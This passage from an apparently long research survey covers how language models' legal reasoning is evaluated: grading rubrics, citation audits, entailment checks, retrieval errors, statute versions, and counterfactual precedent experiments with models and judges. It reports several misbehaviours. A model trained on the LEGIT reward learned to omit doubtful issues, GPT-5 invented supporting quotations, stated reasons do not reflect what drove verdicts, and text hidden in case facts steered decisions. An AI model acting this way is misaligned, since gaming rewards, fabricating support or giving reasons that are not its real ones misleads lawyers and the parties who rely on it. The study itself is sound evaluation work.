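A language model turns each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, the family of a dead man sues an insurance company. The claim that the company must pay is at the top. Below it is the question whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external. That last point depends in turn on the facts, such as whether the man choked or had an existing illness. For a tree with *N* issues below the top, the score is

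Score = 5*F* + (2*V* + 3*K*) / *N*

where *F* is 1 if the predicted order matches the court's and 0 otherwise, *V* is the number of issues the response mentions, and *K* is the number it mentions and decides as the court did. The maximum is 10.

Two groups of Korean lawyers applied the checklists to 44 responses and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Graders from the GPT and Gemini families agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues compared one of the Gemini graders with the lawyers in detail and found that most of its mistakes were giving credit for legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not the same. In the phone case, such a grader might accept "force against the phone" where the issue is force against the person, which distinguishes robbery from snatching.

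GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 5.71. The separate components are more informative than this total, because a response that guesses the right order and analyses nothing gets 5 points, while one that covers every issue and decides three-quarters of them correctly gets only 4.25 if its order is wrong.

Lee and colleagues used them to compare two ways of improving a small model, Gemma-3-4B. Adding ten retrieved statutes and leading cases to the input raised the total by about 0.4 points and improved all three components. The search collection included the authorities cited in the test judgments, so the right source was always available. Reinforcement learning with the LEGIT score as the reward improved the final orders and the conclusions on individual issues, but the model covered fewer issues. Lee and colleagues explain that a wrong conclusion on a sub-issue harms the issue above it more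 than omitting the sub-issue does, so the model learned to avoid doubtful points. Those are often the points a losing party would want to contest.

Issue coverage measures whether the reasons address what the court addressed, so it also differs from completeness as defined earlier. In the second trace of the phone case, the system could discuss force, grip and intention, receive full marks for coverage, and still have based its decision on the man's record.

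Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, directly measured how lenient language-model graders are, though in mathematics. They took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each. Three models then rated how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. A reference grader that saw the original solution and the deleted steps gave 2.2. GPT-4.1 was both the reference grader and one of the three models tested, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

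In another test, Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a faulty version. The graders rejected that step 83% to 95% of the time when shown it and what came before it. When they had to find the fault in the whole solution, they identified the faulty step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported a fault in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. The grader examined most closely, o4-mini, did better on steps full of symbols than on steps in ordinary words. Legal reasoning is nearly all ordinary words, so graders may well do worse on it, although this experiment cannot confirm that. Mittal and Arike say they test faithfulness, but their tasks test whether the steps are present and follow from one another, not whether those steps produced the answer.

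### Whether the cited authority exists

LEGIT leaves out citations because one rule can have many correct sources. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers attached to a single rule on fraudulent transfers, while each judgment cites one or two of them. Citation audits face this problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) use filings in American courts to sort citation errors into five types. They planted such errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some errors that language models had made, and tested whether AI systems could find them. The last column shows results for GPT-5 with search tools.

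| Error | What it would look like for the handbag case | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No court decided such a case | over 80 |
| Mismatched name | The case number belongs to a different case | over 80 |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page concerns something else | 52.8 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the judgment | 95.2 |
| Misrepresentation | The judgment does not support the statement | 83.2 |

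The first two types can be checked against a database. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write 92 legal documents each and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were false or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous, so they take longer to verify.

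*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) sets a harder task. It contains about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 American court opinions. In the main task, a model reads a legal question drawn from an opinion and must name, from memory, the authorities that the court cited. The best of 21 models scored 6.8 out of 100, which shows that models rarely recall the particular authorities on which a court relied. The score does not measure how often models fabricate citations, because a real and relevant case earns nothing if that court did not cite it, and answers were limited to a few hundred words.

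Chen, Yin and Zhou also report a misleading answer rate, the share of low-scoring answers that name a specific authority instead of expressing uncertainty. It exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. Instructing the models to express uncertainty made them abstain more often but did not make their citations more accurate. The models were much better at checking citations, with scores between 40 and 96, than at producing them.

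These results are a reason to compare citations with the search log even when a system retrieves its sources, because the model can also cite authorities from memory. If such a case is real, a database search will confirm that it exists but will not show that it was missing from the model's input.

A failed search doesn't prove that a citation is false either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a check of 40,840 citations on many subjects. When the free database CourtListener could not match an American case, the check classed the case as unverifiable, not fabricated. Overall, 35.4% of the citations were classed as unverifiable. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations were missing from CourtListener's lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

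Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not end it. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford audited commercial legal research tools that use retrieval (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025), and de Martim summarises the result as hallucinated content in a substantial fraction of queries. The audit describes the products of its time, and the 2026 benchmarks discussed here do not provide a current figure for them because they tested general models and experimental systems. De Martim argues that systems with retrieval now tend to make a different kind of error, citing real documents that are out of date or incomplete, or that lack the authority claimed for them. A database search cannot detect any of these errors.

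### How an entailment check works

Evaluators use an entailment check to find out whether a source supports a statement. They split the answer into statements and pair each one with the passage it cites. They then use a model to test whether the passage, taken as true, establishes the statement. The support score is the share of statements that pass. In the phone case, the statement would be that a sudden taking without force against the person is forcible seizure, and the passage would be the text of the handbag case.

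*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests how well language models do this with American case law. The model receives a paragraph with one citation marked, together with the cited page or document, and answers yes or no with a short explanation. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered them in three ways: by substituting an unrelated case, by substituting another case cited in the same document, or by changing only the page number.

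The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, an opinion cited a page of a casino case for the point that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma replaced that page with one about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that does not appear on the substituted page.

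Such inventions were common. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 stated in its explanation that the page expressly contained the point. The explanation is therefore as unreliable as the verdict, and more dangerous, because a busy lawyer may read it instead of the page. Verma concludes that the models recognise that a page is on the right topic and mistake this for support.

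A stricter prompt required the models to look for the quoted words and judge only the page provided. With this prompt, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations, as these results for court opinions show.

| Model | Wrong pages caught (%) | Good citations rejected (%) | Caught, stricter prompt (%) | Rejected, stricter prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
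| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

Suppose a document has 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch about three of the five and reject about 12 of the 95 good ones, so most of its warnings would be false. The models may be somewhat better than this, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, and some of the altered citations may still have been acceptable.

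Search tools do not remove the trade-off between finding errors and avoiding false warnings. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. Part of the difficulty is that many free copies of American judgments lack the official page numbers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports halving the number of wrong citations, while keeping nearly all the correct answers, by accepting a language model's answer only when a much cheaper decision model agreed.

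Even a perfect entailment check would miss some legal defects. The cited page may match the statement but only set out the losing side's argument or a remark outside the *ratio*. The case may come from a lower court whose decisions are not binding. A later court may have overruled it, and CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law. Verma's test deliberately excludes these questions and treats support as yes or no. Lawyers also cite cases by analogy, where the passage does not strictly imply the statement but a court might still accept it.

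### Errors that begin with the search

A statement can match its source and still be wrong if the search returned the wrong source. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) try to separate these search errors from the language model's errors. They wrote 100 difficult questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer and a label marking the passage that contains it. The passages come from a handbook for judges, which they divided into 4,876 pieces.

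Butler and Butler record three things for each answer: whether it agrees with the model answer (correct), whether the retrieved passages support it (grounded), and whether the search found the labelled passage. They sort the failures in a fixed order. An ungrounded answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. A grounded but incorrect answer counts as a retrieval error if the search missed the labelled passage, and as a reasoning error if the search found it.

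They combined three search models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and kept the rest of the system the same. The table gives the average for each search model.

| Search model | Labelled passage found (%) | Correct (%) | Grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52.0 | 76.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 |

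Changing the search model moved the share of correct answers by up to 20 points, while changing the language model moved it by only 1.6 points. Better search also reduced hallucinations. GPT-5.2 gave grounded answers 97% of the time with the best search model and 82% with the worst, so poor search results seem to make it more likely to invent material. Many apparent language model errors on this test therefore start with the search.

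Butler and Butler extend this conclusion to legal systems in commercial use, but 100 questions about one handbook can't support a claim that broad. They founded the company that makes the winning search model and paid for the benchmark, and GPT-5.2 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Their code and data are public, so others can repeat the test.

The results also show that a high support score does not guarantee correct answers. With Text Embedding 3 Large and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96 answers were grounded but only 77 were correct. At least 19 answers were therefore wrong even though a retrieved passage supported them, and a lawyer who checked those answers only against their sources would have approved them all.

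### The right words from the wrong version

An exact quotation from the right article can still misstate the law if the text was not in force at the relevant time. De Martim calls the failure to keep versions apart diachronic blindness. His example is Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights and has included housing only since an amendment in 2000. Asked whether the article included a right to housing in 1999, a system that holds only the current text will wrongly answer yes and quote the article accurately. A system that holds every version may do no better if it searches by similarity, since the versions share most of their words.

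The law can also change while its text stays the same. The Brazilian constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. Court rulings allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal in 1991, disallowed it in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and disallowed it again in 2019. An entailment check on the clause would give the same result in each of those years.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the governing version of a law generally depends on when the events took place, not on the trial date, because new law does not normally apply to earlier conduct. A newer provision may still apply, for instance where it fills a gap or better protects a party's rights. If the legislature had rewritten Article 267 between the theft of the phone and the trial, a checker would first have to work out which version applied. An entailment check skips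 this step and compares the statement with whatever text the system retrieved.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes, looking for two opposite errors: applying a rule that an amendment has replaced, and applying the new rule to facts that the old one governs. An up-to-date collection of statutes helps with the first error but can make the second worse. Prior and colleagues also tested systems that extract the date of the facts and search only the versions valid on that date. They conclude that a legal AI system should treat whether a rule was in force on that date as a hard constraint, not as one factor in a relevance score.

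Building a collection of dated versions takes work because an amending act often states only what changes. Language models are poor at combining those changes with the earlier text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reproduced the amended statute exactly in 50% of cases after a single amendment and in 21% after a chain of amendments. A safer design stores every version with its dates and uses an ordinary program to select the right one by date.

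Few benchmarks check which version of a statute a model uses. *NitiBench+* (2026), an exception, contains 1,670 items from three Thai courts. It pairs the statute in force on the date of each decision with the current text, so testers can measure how much a model's performance drops when it uses the wrong version. The date of decision is convenient because every judgment has one, but it may still select the wrong version for an offence committed before an amendment.

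### Why good scores leave dependence open

Existence checks, entailment checks and grading rubrics all use the written answer, the sources and sometimes a reference such as the court's judgment. These can be identical whether the model took its answer from a source or from its training data, as in the Berlin example of Wallat and colleagues, so even a more careful grader cannot tell which happened.

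Models may well be able to answer correctly without the supplied text. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a test in which models saw only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, and had to choose the case's holding from five options. The strongest models were right about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. A correct and well-supported statement about a well-known precedent is therefore weak evidence that the model used the supplied text.

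Legal RAG Bench supports the same conclusion. With Text Embedding 3 Large and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search found the labelled passage for 52 questions, but 77 answers were correct. At least 25 correct answers were therefore produced without that passage. Only four of all the answers were ungrounded, so at least 21 of the 25 had support in other passages that the search returned. Butler and Butler infer that those passages were probably relevant too. They may have been, but the model may equally have drawn the answer from its training and worded it in a way that the passages happened to support.

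Engel et al. and Butler and Butler both changed what the models received, and outcomes changed as a result. Their experiments are good evidence that, on average, decisions depend on retrieved material. But like GLARE's ablations, they replaced whole sets of material at once, so they do not isolate the effect of a single cited case.

Using support scores as a target could even encourage post-rationalization. A system can get a perfect score by deciding first, then searching for a passage that agrees and discarding those that do not. In the phone case, it would first decide that the charge is snatching. If a checker then rejected the handbag case, it would look for another precedent without changing the charge.

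## Experiments that change the precedent, its recorded outcome or the legal rule

Researchers have run counterfactual tests that alter past cases, the legal provision at issue, or a precedent in a war crimes appeal. Both human judges and a language model decided the appeal, so that experiment also shows how closely the judges' written reasons match what influenced their decisions.

### Past cases with altered outcomes

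A past case in a model's input has two parts, its facts and its recorded outcome, and either could influence the decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies them separately. It uses refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority. These are consumer and claims decisions, not court cases, but the task is similar because the model must apply written rules to facts with past decisions in its input.

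Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in some but not all of four trial runs, so that every request was a close call for that model. For each request they wrote three near-copies with facts that clearly call for approval (strong claims) and three with facts that clearly call for denial (weak claims). The model then decided each request with either the three strong or the three weak claims in its input, all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or all without an outcome.

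This design gives two measures, both in percentage points. The label effect *L* is the effect of the recorded outcomes:

*L* = approval rate with all three past cases marked APPROVE − approval rate with the same cases marked DENY

*L* is averaged over the strong and the weak claims. The facts contrast *F* is the effect of the facts alone:

*F* = approval rate with unmarked strong claims − approval rate with unmarked weak claims

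In one request, a guest wants money back from Airbnb for a five-night flat rental because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported this with a video on the first day and stayed in the flat. The host answered that the tank is small and refills in an hour. Under the paraphrased policy, guests can claim for a missing or broken amenity that the listing promised, but not for a minor inconvenience.

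The weak claims describe the same stay but change the complaint: the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the hot water ran out because the guests left the tap on for an hour, or the guests reported the problem three weeks after checkout, without evidence. In the strong claims, the host cancelled the day before check-in, the flat had no hot water throughout a winter stay, or it had no running water at all.

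| Past cases in the input | Recorded outcome | Refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 of 6 runs |
| Three weak claims | Denied | 0 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Approved | 6 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Not given | 6 of 6 |
| Three strong claims | Not given | 0 of 6 |

If the recorded outcomes had no effect, a split as extreme as 0 of 6 against 6 of 6 would occur about once in 460 tries. Six runs of each version can therefore show that the recorded outcomes matter in a single case when the effect is this large. However, Yao and colleagues picked this request as an illustration, and most effects were smaller.

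The prompt asked the model for a one-sentence reason with each decision. After seeing the weak claims marked as approved, the model wrote that the hot water "is a special amenity that does not function". After seeing the unmarked strong claims, it wrote that the problem "is a minor inconvenience rather than a missing or non-functioning advertised amenity". Both reasons apply the same criterion of the policy, and both would probably pass a check of whether the policy supports them, because the criterion covers broken amenities as well as minor inconveniences. Neither quoted reason mentions the past cases, and Yao and colleagues do not count how often the reasons do. A guest who received the second reason would argue about whether ten minutes of hot water is a minor problem, without knowing that comparison with a flat that had no water had turned an even chance of approval into a refusal. Reasons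 longer than one sentence might disclose more.

Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows.

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Strong claims shown (%) | Weak claims shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| Not given | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Changing the outcomes from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 33.6 points with strong claims and 44.6 points with weak ones, so *L* is +39.1 points (95% interval: 28.7 to 49.0). The effect was positive under all nine policies.

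Some of this could be sound reasoning from precedent. If the company refused a guest who had no running water, consistency is a reason to refuse the weaker claim of a guest who had ten minutes of hot water. Formal models of precedent build on the same idea. But the refusal of a weak claim is no reason to refuse a stronger one, and marking the weak claims as denied still cut approval from 58.5% to 32.1%. DeepSeek therefore also copied outcomes when precedent gave it no reason to.

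The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. *F* was −23.8 points, so past cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request. This effect could outweigh that of correctly recorded approvals. With three strong claims correctly marked as approved, DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests, compared with 51.5% when it saw no past cases. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may use strong claims to identify what the new request lacks, much as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent, or that strong claims may raise its standard for approval. The contrast was almost the same for requests that human annotators would have approved and for those they would have denied, so the data do not favour either explanation.

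A similar contrast could arise in the phone case, where a tug on a phone may look trivial next to the obvious force in the fingers case and the alley case. If this contrast affected the model's output more than the recorded robbery convictions did, the two robbery precedents would lead the model to output snatching, and a reader of the trace would probably assume that the model had disregarded them.

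### Differences between models, and wrong records

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on six other models, listed here from smallest to largest in each family. The request was a close call under one rule, but many of the original near-copies depended on another, such as the deadline for reporting a problem. A second set of near-copies therefore changed only the facts relevant to the first rule. Italics mark estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

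| Model | *L*, original set | *L*, same-rule set | *F*, original set | *F*, same-rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | *−12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *−4.4* | *−3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | *+3.8* | *+2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
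| GPT-6.1 Sol | *−3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest models did not follow the recorded outcomes, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the same-rule set. All six models were still sensitive to the facts. A label effect near zero can hide opposite effects on individual requests, just as a small change in accuracy can hide many changed decisions in an ablation. With the same-rule set, marking the past cases as approved raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the other models, so this selection could partly explain the differences between models.

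Prompt instructions reduced the label effect in DeepSeek but did not remove it. With no added instruction, the effect in this part of the study was 39.0 points. It fell to 21.8 points when the prompt warned that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide, and to 29.1 points when the prompt explicitly told the model not to rely on recorded decisions. In a separate test on fictional policies, letting the model reason before it answered lowered the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. An operator therefore cannot assume that a prompt instruction or longer reasoning has removed the influence of past outcomes.

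The label effect also depends on how similar the precedents are to the new case. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although a facts contrast of −16.7 points remained. Real archives rarely contain three near-copies of a new case, so the 39.6-point figure probably overstates the effect in most archives.

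To approximate a working system, Yao and colleagues put 780 of their invented cases in a database and used a keyword search to choose three for each request. They then reversed every stored outcome. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes, and 15.6 points when the database contained no near-copies of the request. Systems such as GLARE also supply precedents with their recorded outcomes, so a clerical error in the database could spread to new decisions even if the trace correctly listed the cases retrieved.

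Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift towards the reversed outcomes, but the retrieved cases did not improve their decisions. Three people who had not written the materials judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone. Compared with showing no cases, retrieved cases with correct outcomes lowered Opus's agreement with these human answers by 19.7 percentage points and Sol's by 15.4. Without retrieved cases, Sol agreed with them in 94.9% of decisions. The policies did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so the human answers are agreed judgments on close questions and could be wrong. Even so, adding similar cases to ground a strong model's decisions may make those decisions worse.

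### Changing the legal authority while keeping the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, keep the facts of a case the same but change the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in a separate run whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Each time, the model must reason step by step and name the authority it relies on. Sadhu and colleagues count how often it names the right authority and how often its verdict changes.

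They tested seven openly available models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026, on four datasets:

- ECHR asks whether a country violated a given article of the Convention.
- SCOTUS asks whether a US Supreme Court opinion concerns a given area of law.
- ContractNLI asks whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation.
- CaseHOLD asks which of five legal holdings fits an excerpt from a judgment. Here the testers replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe" and left everything else unchanged.

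The ranges in the table run from the lowest model to the highest.

| Dataset | Change | Authority named (%) | Verdict changed (%) | Verdict changed where the right answers differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Article 8 to Article 3 | 80.0–100 | 31.0–58.6 | 21.4–53.3 |
| SCOTUS | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 66.7–100 | 30.0–76.7 | 33.3–66.7 |
| ContractNLI | One contractual obligation to another | 70.0–100 | 43.3–50.0 | 50.0–66.7 |
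| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent to "Doe v. Roe" | No separate figure | 0.0–21.7 | Not applicable |

The models named the authority in almost every answer, which was close to guaranteed because the question contained its name and the prompt required them to state it. A mention of the authority therefore cannot help a reader tell which decisions depend on it.

The changes in verdict are harder to interpret, because changing the article also changes the question, just as asking whether the man who took the phone committed robbery is different from asking whether he committed snatching. If a model answers the two questions differently, it may be relying on what it learned about such cases in training rather than on the text of either article. If it answers no to both, it may be right, because the country may have violated neither article.

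The last column addresses the second difficulty by including only cases in which exactly one of the two answers should be yes. A model with perfect judgment would change its verdict every time, and these models often did so only about half the time. But an unchanged verdict here always means that one of the two answers was wrong, so ordinary legal errors also lower the figure. A model that used the authority in every question and answered 80% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would change its verdict in only 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The shortfall therefore combines failure to use the authority with ordinary legal error, and the experiment cannot show how much comes from each.

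Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning or the authority, and 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. Changing the article had a larger effect in all five models tested, so wording alone does not explain that effect. However, the two Qwen3 models changed their ECHR verdicts more often when the article was replaced with a placeholder that has no legal standing (43.3% and 51.7%) than when it was replaced with another real article (33.3% and 31.0%).

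Each main result comes from 30 cases per model, so a single case changes a percentage by 3.3 points or slightly more. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. The ContractNLI figures in the last column of the table are even less certain, because only 10 to 12 cases per model qualified. The difference between near-universal naming and much less frequent verdict changes is large enough to be reliable despite this uncertainty, but most rankings of one model against another are not reliable.

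The CaseHOLD result may count in the models' favour. The excerpt still described the law after the precedent's name was removed, and a lawyer who read the same passage under another case name should choose the same holding. The low figures show that the models did not need the name, but testing whether they ignored what the precedent decided would require changing its content, as in the edited handbag case.

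### When the model settles on a verdict

Sadhu and colleagues also looked inside the models for a sign of post-rationalization, namely a verdict that forms before the model names its authority. They used a technique called the logit lens. As a model writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts these numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this conversion to the hidden state at the end of each sentence:

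*P*ₜ = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*ₜ))

where *h*ₜ is the hidden state after sentence *t*, LN rescales it, *W* turns it into a score for every possible next word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" is then at least 1.5 times as probable as "no", the model counts as leaning towards yes at that point. The model's commitment point is the earliest sentence from which this leaning stays the same until the end. The ECHR verdicts are phrases of several word fragments, so for that dataset Sadhu and colleagues counted related words among the 200 likeliest continuations instead.

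Sadhu and colleagues found no case, in any model, in which the commitment point came before the first mention of the authority. This does not rule out that the models decided first and cited later, because they usually named the authority in their opening sentence and the measurements began only at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have found no such case even if the model had already settled on a verdict when it read the question. The phrase "not consulted" in their title therefore rests on how the verdicts responded to changes, not on whether the verdict or the citation came first.

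Repeated mentions of an authority were no better as a sign that the verdict depended on it. On the ECHR cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict most often, at 58.6%, but named the article again after its commitment point in only 33.3% of cases. Qwen3-14B named the article again in 70.0% of cases but changed its verdict least often. On the Supreme Court cases, the 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 76.7% of cases and named the authority again in only 10.0%. Text hidden in the case facts could also steer the verdicts when it told the model what to conclude.

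### One appeal before federal judges

Human judges are a useful comparison because courts accept their written reasons every day. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered version of a real appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. An army chief had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was committing war crimes. Both sides agreed that the chief had not directed this help at particular crimes, so the only question was whether aiding and abetting requires such "specific direction".

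The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a recent decision of the same appeals chamber that described specific direction as part of the offence, and others received one that rejected the requirement. Both precedents were weak, because a judge could dismiss the relevant passage as *obiter dictum* or distinguish the case. The defendant was either Vuković, a Serb who had publicly mocked the tribunal, or Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret. Nationality and remorse have no bearing on whether the law requires specific direction. The following totals come from each judge's decision and reasons, which are reproduced in the paper's *Online Appendix*.

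| Version of the case | Judges who upheld the conviction |
|---|---|
| Vuković | 13 of 15 |
| Horvat | 7 of 17 |
| Precedent requiring specific direction | 9 of 14 |
| Precedent rejecting the requirement | 11 of 18 |

The rate of upheld convictions differed by 45 percentage points between the defendants but by only three between the precedents, and those three points were in the opposite direction from the precedents' legal effect. Law professors surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

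Three judges seem to have recorded a reversal by mistake, since their reasons argue for upholding the conviction. After correcting these entries, 14 of 15 judges upheld Vuković's conviction and 9 of 17 upheld Horvat's, which still leaves a gap of 40 percentage points. The two defendants also differed in several ways, including their armies, the towns involved and their later careers, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

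The judges' written reasons suggest almost the opposite of these results. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and no judge gave the defendant's character or attitude as a ground for the decision. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it because it came after the war.

The precedent changed what judges wrote more than what they decided. Of the nine judges who discussed the precedent favouring the defence, two followed it. Of the 11 who discussed the one favouring the prosecution, eight did. One judge upheld Vuković's conviction on the ground that any contrary statement in the defence precedent was *dicta* and "not necessary to the decision". Another upheld it with the prosecution precedent, admitted that this too was *dicta*, and wrote, "I believe this dicta should be transformed into decisional law". Both positions are legally respectable, and the judges may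 have found the prosecution's argument better. That would explain why they treated the precedents differently, but not why judges upheld Horvat's convictions so much less often.

Later experiments make it risky to generalise from 32 judges and one case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Their study has the advantage of a preregistered design. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries a war crimes appeal and reported no precedent effects. Holste and Spamann (2023), in their review *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, describe the effect of law in such experiments as "puzzlingly weak". Precedent's influence on judges is therefore hard to detect in the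 laboratory, and the sympathy effect may be specific to the original case.

A stronger precedent seemed to matter to judges in China. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 judges the same kind of appeal with one of three precedents. 60% reversed the conviction when the precedent strongly favoured the defendant, compared with 18% when it weakly favoured the defendant and 14% when it weakly favoured the prosecution. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. According to computer records of what they read, they spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on statutes, and 68% opened the precedent first.

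These omissions occurred because China's Supreme People's Court at the time forbade courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases. The Chinese judges followed this rule in their written reasons but still seem to have followed the precedent when deciding the case. This result also calls for caution, because Spamann's larger study included China and reported no precedent effects. If it holds, a model trained on Chinese judgments would learn from reasons that regularly leave out an influential source.

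### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the American experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, GPT-4o followed the precedent in more than 90% of its decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had already found the same pattern in 91 American law students.

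Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o's responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. On this one factor, its stated reasons matched its measured behaviour, while the federal judges' reasons did not match theirs.

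This is good evidence that GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent, but it does not show that the model used the precedent well. Both precedents were weak, and a careful lawyer could have declined to follow either. The model may also have had an easier task than the judges in the original experiment. Rapoport, a law professor writing with a federal judge, describes the model's materials as including summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute, whereas the judges received very long documents and had limited time to search them. The original experiment was also published eight years before GPT-4o's release, so the model's training data may have included a description of it.

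Posner has since compared judges with newer AI models on a different problem, choosing which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But Posner said of the models' explanations that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Consistent results do not show that the stated reasons are the real ones, because a model could apply the same unstated consideration in every case.

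GPT-4o followed the precedent in the appeal, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol disregarded the recorded outcomes in the refund requests. A model that followed the official legal sources in each setting would produce both results. The precedent in the appeal was a senior court's statement about an open question of law, whereas the recorded outcomes were earlier applications of rules that the model already had and was instructed to apply. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running the same model through both experiments.

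### Dependence and completeness in people and machines

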